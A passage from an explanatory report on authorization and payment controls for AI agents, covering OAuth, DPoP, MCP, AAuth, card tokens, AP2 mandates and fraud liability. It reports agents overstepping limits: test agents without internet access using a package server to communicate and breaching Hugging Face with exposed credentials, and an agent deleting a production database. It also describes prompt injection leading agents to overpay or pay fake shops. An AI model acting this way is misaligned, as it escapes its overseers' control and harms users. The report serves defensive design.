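Most services that let outside software into a user's account use OAuth instead of capability tokens. In OAuth, an *authorization server* signs the user in, gets their consent and issues a token. The service that holds the data then checks the token on every request. One company often runs both. The application that requests access is called the *client*. For an agent, the client is the harness, because the harness sends the requests.

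### One OAuth grant

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to the servers that supply agents with tools, and its flow is typical. If Ana asks an agent to summarise files that she keeps with a storage service, the grant goes like this:

1. The harness requests a file without a token. The service refuses. Its reply contains the scope that the request needs, "files:read", and the address of a document that identifies its authorization server.
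2. The harness makes up a random secret and opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The link contains the harness's client ID, the scope, the address of the storage service and a hash of the secret, which is a short code that nobody can turn back into the secret.
3. Ana signs in, reads what the application is asking for and approves it.
4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the harness with a temporary code.
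5. The harness exchanges the code for an access token. It has to send the secret too, so somebody who intercepted only the code can't use it. This protection is called PKCE.
6. The harness repeats its request with the token. The service checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, that the authorization server issued it for this service, and that its scope covers the request.

Ana's password never reaches the agent, and the harness can keep the token out of the model's input.

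If the agent later tries to save its summary, the service refuses again and requires "files:write". The harness then sends Ana back to the consent page, a process called *step-up authorization*. This is useful when hidden text in a file caused the attempt, because Ana sees a request for a permission her task doesn't need. It protects her only if she reads the request and the agent can't approve it itself, which an agent that operates her browser might be able to do.

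Step-up also has a drawback. The specification recommends that the harness request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it keeps the access it still needs. The agent's permissions therefore grow as the task goes on, whereas Silverlock's ratchet shrinks them.

### Permissions finer than "read" and "write"

OAuth doesn't define specific scopes, so each provider decides how narrow to make them. The cloud company DigitalOcean uses scopes for the API tokens that customers create by hand. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* describes a scope that only allows deleting managed databases. A customer who adds it to a token must also add four scopes for reading related information, such as the list of databases. A customer who wants a token for web domains can leave out all five. If Railway had offered similar scopes, PocketOS could have had a token for its domains that couldn't delete anything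 else.

The scope still covers an operation rather than a particular database, so it can't separate staging from production by itself. Railway's project tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a provider needs to combine both kinds of limit.

Neither limit helps with a value that changes every time, such as the price of a purchase. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replaces the fixed name with a structured description. The harness could request a "payment" permission with an amount of $60 and a particular shop as the payee. The authorization server shows Ana these details, and the token either contains them or refers to them. If hidden text then leads the agent to send $600, or to pay somebody else, the bank can refuse because the request doesn't match. The restrictions resemble those on a macaroon, except that the authorization server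 writes them and the holder can't add more without going back to it.

Hardt doubts that this will work widely, because the client and the service have to agree on the meaning of every type and field. He calls it "workable within a single API but combinatorially explosive across arbitrary services". Hardt is promoting a rival protocol, but his objection is fair for a general assistant that uses dozens of services, each with its own vocabulary. It is much weaker for banks, because most payments need the same few fields, and an exact amount matters most for payments.

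### The intended recipient

An agent hands its token to every service it calls, and one of those services may be malicious. If the token also works elsewhere, the malicious service can present it there and act as the agent.

Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) let the harness specify which service a token is for. In Ana's grant, the indicator was the address in step 2. The authorization server writes that address into the token as its *audience*, and every other service should refuse the token.

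The protection depends on the authorization server supporting the extension and on each service making the check. Fett, Campbell and colleagues write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that restricting a token's audience has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". They propose tying the token to a key instead.

### Possession of a key

With DPoP (RFC 9449), the harness creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public one. For each request, the harness signs a small proof with the private key. The proof contains:

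- the request's method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting
- its web address, without the part after the question mark
- the time and a unique number
- a hash of the token

The service verifies the signature and compares these details with the request it received. A thief who has only the token can't produce a new proof, and a malicious service can't reuse an old one at another address.

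The DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request. In *DPoP & resource leaks*, a working-group discussion, one participant gives the example of a bank that reads the amount and destination account from the body. An attacker who obtains a genuine payment request could change both and resend it with the same token and proof, and the signature would still be valid.

Encryption normally protects a request in transit, so an attacker would have to get the proof from another source, such as a careless log. The service should also accept a proof for only a few seconds or minutes, and it can refuse any proof whose unique number it has seen before. Fett and colleagues note that this last check isn't always practical when several servers handle requests without sharing records. They left the request body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, but a service can require extra signed fields, and a bank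 that accepts payments from agents probably should.

Like other key-bound tokens, DPoP tokens give much less protection if an attacker can run code where the agent runs. The attacker can generate proofs dated in the future, copy them elsewhere and use them later. A service can block these proofs by supplying an unpredictable number that each proof must include. This is worth doing for agents that have a command line, because hidden text may get them to run an attacker's code.

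### Acting for the user or as the user

All these checks can succeed without the service identifying whether Ana or her agent sent the request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways to handle this, impersonation and delegation. In both, a program gives the authorization server a token that represents Ana and receives a new one.

In *impersonation*, the new token identifies only Ana, so the service treats the agent as if it were her. In *delegation*, the token identifies Ana as the account holder and the agent in a second field, "act". If the agent deletes a file, the service's log attributes the deletion to Ana under impersonation and to the agent acting for Ana under delegation.

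The difference affects access decisions as well as logs. A service that sets a ceiling on what agents can do, as Snowflake does, can use the "act" claim to recognize them. But the claim can't expose an agent that hides. If an agent finds Ana's API key on her disk and uses it, the service can't distinguish the agent's requests from Ana's.

If Ana's assistant passes work to another agent, such as a booking agent, the "act" field can contain another "act" field, so that the token lists the whole chain. Under the standard, however, services should base their decisions only on Ana and the latest agent, and treat the earlier agents as information. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications don't represent this relationship consistently across different kinds of token, and proposes a common form.

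Hardt, by contrast, removed the chain from AAuth, his proposed protocol for agents. He argues that a service can already identify its immediate caller from the signature and has no relationship with the agents further up the chain, so it can't evaluate them. Listing them also reveals which tools a person uses. His argument is convincing for everyday decisions, but after an incident the service would have to get the chain from a server that represents the user.

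### The overlap of three sets of permissions

Delegation lets a provider calculate what an agent may do from three sets. If *U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the user has granted the agent, and *R* is what the provider's rules allow an agent to do with the resource, then the agent's effective permission is

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *R*,

the actions that appear in all three. Silverlock's design for operator gates uses the same principle.

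Suppose Ana can read, edit and delete files in a staging folder and a production folder. She lets her agent read and edit them, but the provider doesn't let agents edit files in the production folder.

| Action | User | Agent's grant | Provider's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read staging or production | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Edit staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Edit production | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
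| Delete staging | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read another customer's files | No | No | No | Refused |

If the agent used Ana's own credential, the service couldn't apply her grant or the rule about agents, so the agent could edit and delete everything she can.

Limiting a program to the rights it shares with its user is the wrong rule when the program needs rights that the user shouldn't have. In Hardy's example, this rule would have protected the billing file but stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because ordinary users couldn't write to the statistics file either. Hardt describes a modern version, in which a travel service has to charge a card through a payment processor that neither the traveller nor the agent can use directly. AAuth therefore doesn't require each step's permissions to be a subset of the previous step's, as a macaroon would. This makes AAuth more flexible,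 but the service loses the simple guarantee that rights only get narrower.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) matters here because so many agents use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year, though automated builds probably account for many of these downloads. Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers.

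The authorization rules are in the main specification and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). The rules distinguish what software must do from what it should do.

| Party | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Name the intended server whenever it asks for a token; use PKCE, and stop if the authorization server doesn't support it | Ask only for the scopes it needs |
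| Tool server | Publish which authorization server it uses; refuse tokens issued for anyone else; never pass a client's token on to another service | List the scopes a refused request needs |
| Authorization server | Send codes only to return addresses registered in advance | Issue short-lived access tokens; identify itself in its replies |

The last item concerns the *mix-up attack*, in which a malicious authorization server could trick a harness that uses several servers into handing over a code issued by an honest one. The July revision requires the harness to check that the sender is the server it expected. The protection is incomplete for now, because the harness still proceeds if a server omits its identity and never advertised that it would include it. According to the specification, a later version is expected to make this identification compulsory.

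Because of the ban on passing tokens along, a server that stands between an agent and another company's API has to get its own token for that API. A related danger arises if the server uses one client ID there for all its users. Once a user, Ana, has approved that ID, the other company may skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register their own client with the server and send Ana a link. If she clicks it, the attacker may receive an authorization code for her account without her being asked for consent. To prevent this, which is known as the confused deputy problem, the specification requires the server itself to get Ana's consent for each new client.

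Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorization in the revision and points out that all of them build on existing ideas. They adapt established OAuth practice to clients that deal with many servers at once. This helps adoption because companies can reuse their existing identity systems.

### What it leaves to the server

Authorization is optional in the protocol. A server on the internet that offers it should follow the specification. A server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages directly with the harness should instead take its credentials from its environment, typically from settings on that machine. How safe those credentials are depends on how their creator set them up. The PocketOS token also came from a file on a developer's machine.

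The specification also has no rules for individual tools or for the values in a call. A shop's server has to check that a token was meant for it, but it can then let any holder refund any amount to any account. According to the specification, the scopes a request needs may depend on its arguments, so the server could accept "refund:small" up to $100 and require "refund:large" above that, but it doesn't have to. Mellafe Zuvic found the same gap on the agent's side, so a refund can pass through a toolkit and a server that both follow their documentation without either one checking the amount.

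A provider's poor choice of scopes can also affect agents through the defaults. If a server's refusal doesn't list the scopes it needs, the harness requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if the provider includes every scope, any agent that uses the list by default will request them all.

Companies can also have an administrator consent on users' behalf. Anthropic describes an extension that lets an administrator approve a connection once, after which employees get access according to their groups in the company's identity system. Employees then don't face a consent page for each tool, which should help with approval fatigue, but if the administrator approves too much, the whole group gets the excess access.

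### AAuth

In OAuth, the authorization server usually issues a client's identity, so GitHub doesn't recognize an ID issued by Google. This works badly for agents, which find services as they work, without a developer having registered them in advance. API keys don't require the client to register, but Hardt argues that a secret people have to copy to a machine eventually leaks.

AAuth gives each running agent its own key and an identifier that looks like an email address, such as "assistant@vendor.example". The September 2026 draft works as follows:

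1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. An *agent provider*, for example the company that makes the agent, issues a token that ties the public key to the identifier. The token should last no longer than 24 hours.
2. The agent signs every request with its private key and includes the token.
3. The service fetches the agent provider's public keys from the provider's website. It verifies the token and the signature, and then decides whether to allow the request.

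The service doesn't need any earlier contact with the agent. Because the identifier belongs to one running copy of the agent, the service can block a copy that misbehaves without blocking the others. Like a DPoP proof, the signature covers the method and address of a request but not necessarily its body, so a service that needs the body signed must explicitly require it.

A signature proves that today's caller is the same agent as yesterday's, but not that the agent is safe, since an attacker can buy a domain name and set up an agent provider. One passage in the draft lets a self-hosted agent act as its own provider, but another requires a separate one. Either way, a sensible service would give an unknown agent very little access, perhaps to public data at a low rate, and more once the agent or its provider has a track record.

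#### When the agent's identity stays hidden

In the simplest of AAuth's five modes, the service decides whether to allow access based on the agent's identity. Most of the other modes involve a *person server*, which the user chooses to act on their behalf.

| Mode | What the service learns | Who establishes it | Does it receive the agent's identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | Agent provider | Yes |
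| Resource-managed | Which person the agent acts for | The service's own login | Yes |
| Person identity | Which person | Person server | No |
| Person-server authorization | Which person, and the scope they approved | Person server | No |
| Federated authorization | Which person, and a decision under the service's policy | The service's own policy server | No |

In three modes, the service never receives the identifier that AAuth was designed to provide. Hardt withholds it deliberately, because services that could see which product was calling could favour some agents and block others. Hiding the identifier also lets Ana keep her account and its history when she changes assistants.

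The drawback of these modes is that a service can't block an agent product it knows is faulty. In the federated mode, the service's policy server still receives the agent's token and can refuse access, so a provider that wants to block faulty products can use that mode. A small provider without a policy server would have to choose between knowing which agent is making a request and relying on the person server.

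Hardt also criticises the Model Context Protocol because a method called Dynamic Client Registration gives a client a different ID at every server. This criticism is partly out of date, since the July revision keeps the method only for compatibility and recommends that a client use a web address as its ID everywhere. But the address identifies an application, such as Cursor, not the copy on Ana's laptop. According to the specification, this kind of ID also can't by itself stop impersonation when a client receives its authorization codes on the user's own computer. AAuth's claim to stronger identity is therefore still valid, but its advantage is smaller than Hardt suggests.

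#### Adding the purpose

AAuth can also convey some of the purpose that an ordinary request leaves out. An agent may propose a *mission*, a plain-language description of its task such as "plan and book a trip to Japan for two, budget around $5,000". Once the person approves it, the person server compares each new token request with the mission and with what the agent has done so far. If the agent requests access to a personnel database while planning a holiday, the person server can refuse the request or ask about it.

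The services receive only a code that identifies the mission, which protects the user's privacy. A person server may leave its decisions to another AI model, and that model reads a justification written by the agent. An agent fooled by hidden text could write a persuasive one. The approved list of tools on the agent's own machine isn't enforceable, and Hardt calls the token for remote resources "the only hard control AAuth offers".

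### How long a token should last

A stolen token is useful only until it expires, so designers keep lifetimes short. In AAuth, the token that grants access lasts at most an hour. The agent gets it in exchange for a signed description of a request, and that description should expire within five minutes. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't give a number.

Agents' tasks are getting longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes about half the time, and that length has grown rapidly. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent may finish much sooner, or take longer if it has to wait for test runs and approvals.

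AAuth recommends renewing a token when fewer than five minutes remain, so a one-hour token covers 55 minutes of work. A three-hour run would need four tokens, and a 24-hour run would need 27. Asking a user to approve the same access 27 times is impractical, so renewal has to work without user approval.

OAuth solves this with a *refresh token*, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. The harness sends it only to the authorization server, so a malicious service never receives it. But someone who steals it from the harness's computer can keep getting access long after the first access token expires. For clients that can't keep their own credentials secret, such as an application on a laptop, the Model Context Protocol requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If the thief and the harness both use the same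 refresh token, the authorization server can detect the theft and cancel the grant.

AAuth has no refresh tokens. When access runs out, the agent goes back to the service for a new description of the access it needs and takes that description to the person server. The service can then narrow the scope, ask for more proof or refuse. This is better for a long task, because conditions may have changed since the user approved it. However, the task stops if the person server is down.

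Sometimes an agent needs a new permission while its user is asleep. Tabata expects this to become more common as agents keep working long after the user's last message. With ordinary step-up, the harness has to wait and then send its request again. AAuth also lets the service hold the original request until the agent returns with approval. The service must then carry out the request only once, even if its reply gets lost and the agent asks again, which for a payment matters as much as the approval.

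Short token lifetimes do little against an agent that misuses its own token. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so a five-minute token would have given it enough time. A provider can instead make permissions for more dangerous actions expire sooner. For example, it can let an agent read for an hour but delete only one named volume, once, after a person has confirmed the deletion.

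## Controls in card and payment networks

Card networks and banks already decide on each payment separately. A bank can refuse a purchase that exceeds a limit or looks like fraud, without knowing what the buyer wanted or what software sent the request. Visa and Mastercard are now adapting these checks to agents, and Google has published a protocol in which users and agents sign what they approve.

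### Who can refuse a payment

When Ana buys shoes online with a card, the shop sends the payment request to its *acquirer*, the company that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes the request to the *network*, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes it to the *issuer*, the bank that gave Ana the card. The issuer's answer returns along the same path, and each party can stop the purchase.

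| Party | How it can refuse |
|---|---|
| Cardholder | Declines to approve the purchase, sets a limit or freezes the card |
| Merchant | Rejects the order or asks the buyer to confirm it |
| Acquirer | Refuses to submit the payment, for example because it suspects the shop |
| Network | Rejects a card token that is invalid or outside its limits |
| Issuer | Declines because of a limit, a lack of funds or suspected fraud |

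The issuer usually makes the main decision because it runs Ana's account. But from an ordinary card payment it learns the amount, the shop and the type of business, and usually nothing about the items, so only the shop knows which shoes it is selling.

### An agent's card token

An agent with Ana's card number could use it at almost any online shop, and so could anyone who copied the number. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, gives the agent an *agentic token* instead. Visa has a similar programme called Visa Intelligent Commerce.

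Card tokens are older than agents. Phone wallets use them so that shops don't receive the real card number. With an agent, a purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Ana adds her card to the agent's app. Her bank confirms that the card is hers, and Mastercard issues a token, a substitute number that stands for the card.
2. Ana sets limits. The agent may spend up to $200 at one named shop before Friday.
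3. The agent finds shoes for $190 and sends the shop the token with a one-time code for this payment.
4. The shop sends both through its acquirer to Mastercard.
5. Mastercard checks the code, identifies the agent that the token belongs to and compares the payment with Ana's limits. If everything matches, it replaces the token with the card number and asks the bank.
6. The bank sees that an agent is buying, checks Ana's account and approves or declines.

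A thief who copied the token from the shop's records couldn't produce the next one-time code. Ana's limits also apply whatever the model does, and Mastercard says they cover every purchase the agent makes, including recurring ones.

Agent Pay can also pass on more information than an ordinary card payment does. Mastercard lists the cart's contents, the transaction limits and the period in which the approval is valid, and says merchants may use this record to avoid or resolve disputes. The record would show that the agent put trail shoes in the cart, but to recognize the mistake, the bank would also need to know that Ana had asked for road shoes.

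Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season*. Availability is weak evidence of how many purchases agents make. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) reports a survey in which 45% of consumers were comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase and 95% had at least one concern.

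### Virtual cards

Businesses have long used a simpler version of the same control. A *virtual card* is an extra card number that an issuer creates for a particular purpose, with its own limits. A travel agency might pay a hotel with a number that works once, for up to $600, during the week of the guest's stay. If someone steals the number after the hotel has charged it, they can't use it.

An operator can give an agent a virtual card without waiting for shops to change anything, because shops process it like any other card. An agentic token needs more cooperation from the payment industry.

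The virtual card has two drawbacks. Anyone who copies its number and security code can generally use them until the card is used up, as with a bearer token. The shop and the bank also can't tell from the card alone that an agent is buying, so they can't apply rules specific to agents.

Limits by type of business are common on virtual cards but coarse. A card that works only at shoe shops can still be used to buy any shoes, and a department store sells shoes and televisions under the same business code. For a single small purchase, though, a virtual card with a low spending limit probably provides most of the protection that an agentic token would, because both protect mainly by capping the amount spent.

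### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Many shops block automated visitors, so a shop might turn Ana's agent away before it reaches the payment page. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell Visa-approved agents from other bots.

VentureBeat describes three kinds of information that an approved agent sends:

- its intent, meaning whether it wants to look at products or buy something
- data that shows whether the customer already has an account with the shop
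- payment details, if the shop needs them

The agent signs its request, much as in AAuth. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. The shop can also leave the check to the company that delivers its web pages, which compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents.

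Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives a sample request whose signature covers the website's address, the page, the key's identifier, the time of signing, an expiry time one hour later and a random value for detecting copied requests.

Like a DPoP proof, that signature leaves out the request body. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, the agent signs the customer data and the payment data separately with the same key. Visa says the check shows that a request is authentic and unaltered, but this is true only of the parts a signature covers. A shop that accepts orders from agents should therefore check all three signatures.

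If they are valid, the shop knows that someone with an approved agent's key signed this request recently. This is good evidence of which agent is calling, but much weaker evidence of what Ana wants, because the agent itself declares what it intends to do, and an agent that has been fooled still produces valid signatures.

Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

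### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) represents the user's approval as a *mandate*, a signed record of what the user allows. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The *checkout mandate* covers the items and goes to the shop. The *payment mandate* covers the payment and goes to the shop's payment processor and to Ana's *credential provider*, which holds her payment details, as a digital wallet does. It may also go to the card network. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds.

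If Ana is present, she sees the finished order and approves both mandates. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she approves *open* mandates, which contain conditions. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for one specific order:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They list the acceptable shoes, the permitted shops, a maximum of $200 and an expiry time.
2. A *trusted surface* shows them to Ana. This is a screen that runs ordinary code and no language model. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
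3. The agent chooses a pair of shoes, and the shop signs an order with the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its private key.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates against Ana's conditions and creates a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets Ana's conditions on items and shops. It then starts the payment, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
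7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

In the sample that accompanies AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one merchant for one hour, and the agent pays $199.

The signatures prove different things to different parties.

| Signed record | Who signs | Who checks it | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Shop | Shop, and anyone who settles a dispute | The shop offered these items at this price |
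| Open checkout mandate | Trusted surface | Shop | The key's holder vouches for Ana's approval of these items and shops |
| Open payment mandate | Trusted surface | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the network | The key's holder vouches for her approval of these payment limits |
| Closed mandates | Agent | The same parties as for the matching open mandate | The agent that Ana's mandates name chose this order and payment |
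| Receipts | Shop and processor | Agent, and anyone who settles a dispute | The shop or the processor accepted or refused the request |

PayPal explains the shop's signature, in the protocol's first version, as a guarantee that it will fulfil the order.

AP2 allows the trusted surface to sign with either Ana's key or a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. In the second case, the shop and the credential provider rely on a list of companies they trust, and the signature proves that the company vouches for Ana's approval. That would be weak evidence if Ana and the company disagreed about what she had approved.

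None of the signatures proves that the agent understood Ana. The agent writes the text of the mandates, so it can introduce a misunderstanding in step 1, and Ana can catch it only by reading the screen in step 2.

AP2 also limits what each party learns. The payment mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed order instead of the items, so the bank can confirm that the payment belongs to the order without seeing what was ordered. AP2 requires the shop to use a signature method with some randomness, so identical orders have different hashes and nobody can identify the shoes by comparing the hash with those of known orders. This privacy also prevents the bank from noticing that the shoes are wrong.

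The current version of AP2 doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, so it has no equivalent yet of the attenuation that macaroons allow. The first version also listed problems for others to solve, including payment tokens that exist long before the purchase and who should vouch for signing keys. Samples from AP2 and Cloudflare both use elliptic-curve signatures, so the cryptographic findings of December 2026 create the same uncertainty here as for other agent tokens.

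### A $200 limit and the wrong shoes

Suppose Ana asks her agent for road running shoes in size 39 and sets a $200 limit per purchase. The table shows how the limit would apply to four orders.

| Order | Result | Did Ana want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes for $900 | Refused | No |
| Trail shoes in size 42 for $190 | Accepted | No |
| The right shoes for $190, plus $15 for delivery | Refused | Probably |
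| The right shoes for $190, ordered twice | Both accepted | Only one pair |

The network or the bank can apply the limit perfectly and still get three of these orders wrong, because it compares two numbers and can't tell from them what Ana meant. The limit is still useful because it reduces the cost of a misunderstanding from $900 to $190.

Better limits would correct the outcome in some of the rows. AP2 has a budget condition for repeated purchases, which caps the total of the new payment and all earlier ones. With a budget of $200, the payment for the second pair would be rejected. Ana could also raise the limit to $210 to allow for delivery, but the agent could then spend $210 on the wrong shoes.

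A list of acceptable items handles the case of the trail shoes. The open checkout mandate can name exact products, and the shop must refuse an order for anything else. AP2's sample names a gold sneaker in a women's size 9, so an order for another size would fail because its product number is different. Ordinary code can therefore check part of Ana's intent.

The list works only if someone knows the exact product in advance. If Ana leaves the choice to the agent, the agent also writes the list, and a fake review could lead it to add the trail shoes. The shop would then correctly accept them because they are on the list.

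Some requests don't fit in a list. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. AP2's first version let the user sign a plain-language description of such a request. The current version defines two conditions for checkout mandates, lists of merchants and lists of items. Others can add new conditions, but ordinary code has to be able to check them. That makes the checks predictable, but they leave out preferences like "as close as possible".

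The seller can instead ask the buyer to come back. In AP2's example, three kinds of seat meet the request, and the ticket seller asks the buyer to choose one. It could also sell the cheapest qualifying tickets without asking. Interrupting the buyer may lose the sale, but choosing badly for the buyer can lead to returns and unhappy customers. For shoes with free returns, many shops would probably take the order without asking.

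### What fraud figures say about tokens and authentication

The best official figures come from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), which collect data from payment companies across the European Economic Area (EEA). These figures cover card payments in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), fraud made up 0.033% of the value of card payments in 2024, or €1.3 billion. The rate was 0.007% for payments in person and 0.091% for remote payments, such as online purchases. Agents mostly buy online, so most of their payments are of the type with the higher fraud rate.

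Thieves who used stolen card details caused 56% of remote card fraud by value, and about 83% of card fraud was remote. Stolen details therefore account for roughly

0.83 × 0.56 × €1.3 billion ≈ €0.6 billion.

Card tokens with one-time codes should prevent this kind of theft, because copied details no longer work. But €0.6 billion is an upper limit for the benefit in that year, since some thieves would find another method. The report's breakdown of card fraud also doesn't separate tokens from ordinary card numbers, so it can't show how much tokens have already helped. Mastercard says its agentic tokens protect payment data and improve approval rates, but it has a commercial interest in promoting them.

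The figures are more informative about *strong customer authentication*, which requires buyers to prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. EU law requires it for most electronic payments, with exceptions for low-risk purchases and some other cases. The fraud rate for card payments was twice as high without it as with it within the EEA, and three times as high by value when the merchant's payment company was outside the EEA.

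These comparisons are observational. Banks often skip strong authentication for payments they consider safe, which should make its effect look smaller than it is. But criminals look for payments that don't require it, so part of the difference may be fraud that has moved from one group to the other. For bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication, which the EBA and ECB attribute to its use on larger and riskier transfers. Even so, the difference for cards is large and appeared throughout 2022 to 2024, so strong authentication probably reduces card fraud.

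For remote payments, EU law also requires *dynamic linking*. When Ana approves a payment, this produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. A closed AP2 mandate works in much the same way, but is also tied to the order.

An agent that buys while Ana is asleep can't get her fingerprint to approve the payment. The closest established case is probably a merchant-initiated payment, such as a subscription, where the buyer authenticates once and the merchant charges the card later. The fraud rate for remote merchant-initiated payments was 0.15% in the first half of 2024 and 0.12% in the second, compared with 0.091% for all remote card payments that year. Approval in advance seems to carry some extra risk, though a mandate limited to one shop, $200 and one hour is much narrower than most subscriptions.

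Authentication does little when a criminal persuades the real customer to pay. Such deception accounted for about 9% of remote card fraud by value, but 74% of bank transfer fraud, up from 65% a year earlier. EBA (2025) warns that this type of fraud is growing and needs new countermeasures. An agent fooled by hidden text is in a similar position to a customer who has been scammed. If tokens make stolen card details worthless, criminals will have more reason to deceive agents.

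### Who pays for the wrong shoes

If the agent buys the $190 trail shoes, who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the limit doesn't cover use by someone with the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority. In the EU, a bank generally has to refund a payment that the customer didn't consent to.

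Ana chose the agent, gave it a token and approved the limit. Her bank would probably treat the payment as authorised under either law, although the American definition refers to a "person" and legislators weren't thinking of software.

The card networks' dispute rules wouldn't help Ana much either. A cardholder can usually dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or don't match their description, but the shop sent the trail shoes that the agent ordered. If Ana had approved the finished order, her signed mandate would be evidence against her. AP2's first version describes almost the same case, in which an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart.

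Ana's best remedy is to send the shoes back. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for return postage. In the United States, returns mostly depend on the shop's policy. The signed order in AP2's sample allows returns within 30 days, so the buyer has proof of the terms. Concert tickets for a fixed date are generally exempt from the EU rule, so the wrong seats could cost her more than the shoes.

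If the $900 purchase went through despite a signed limit of $200, however, somebody failed to make a check, and the mandates would show it. It would be reasonable for that party to pay, as merchants without chip readers came to do for some card fraud. But AP2 doesn't specify who pays. Its first version leaves each payment network to set its own liability rules, and the current version treats the details of dispute resolution as out of scope.

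If a thief steals Ana's card details and uses them with another agent, the usual fraud protection applies. In the EU, a payment company that uses an exemption to skip strong authentication is liable for unauthorised payments, so it has a reason to be careful about which agent purchases it lets through without asking the customer.

The least settled case is when hidden text on a web page leads an agent to pay a fake shop. Ana gave the agent authority to buy shoes, and a criminal misused it. Her bank could argue that she authorised the agent's purchases, while she could reply that she never agreed to this one. The EBA and ECB accept that authenticating a payment doesn't automatically make it authorised, which leaves room for her argument. If the fake shop never sends the shoes, she can also dispute the charge as an ordinary failure to deliver, and the signed order would support her.

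She would have less protection if the agent had paid by bank transfer. In 2024, users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in the EEA and 38% of those from card fraud. Their share of card losses ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. Based on these figures, a card is the safer choice for an agent in most of the EEA, even if both payment methods have the same spending limit.

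Ana might also try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent. AP2's first version suggests that responsibility should usually fall on the user, the merchant or the issuer, and on the agent only when a decisive choice it made was wrong. In that case, any compensation would have to come from the company. Whether it pays will depend on its terms of service and on how courts apply consumer law to an agent that stayed within its limit but bought the wrong thing.

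## Which threats each kind of check stops

A spending limit can stop a thief from buying a $900 television, but not an agent from buying the wrong shoes. Other checks also stop some threats and miss others, so this section compares the three placements one threat at a time.

### Simpler threats

Even simple checks work fairly well against an honest mistake like the one at PocketOS, because the agent isn't trying to get past them. Against prompt injection, a narrow token or a gate with fixed rules is more dependable than the model's own resistance, but neither prevents misuse of a permission the agent needs for its task. Only the provider can refuse a stolen token, because the thief can use it without going through the victim's agent or gate.

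A hostile operator controls the checks inside the agent, but if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can still block requests or close the operator's account. If the model is open-weight, only the provider of the resource can stop the agent, and it often can't tell that a customer is using a valid account for a scam.

An agent may also pursue an aim of its own, or pursue its task in ways nobody allowed. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes how this happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's test agents, which had no direct internet access, used a server for downloading software packages to communicate with each other. They then combined previously unknown software flaws with publicly exposed credentials to reach Hugging Face's systems. The usual production harness and instructions can make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer in tests,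 but they don't rule it out.

Preventing permitted but unwanted actions, such as buying the wrong shoes, depends mostly on how well the agent understands its user. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a gate that derives its rules from the user's request. They acknowledge that if the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the gate has no basis for blocking the deletion. A confirmation step or an undo period may let the user catch the error.

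Some harm involves no protected resource. If an agent drafts a scam message and the user sends it by hand, no tool call reaches a gate or a provider, so only the model's training and filters can prevent the harm.

### Sequences of permitted actions

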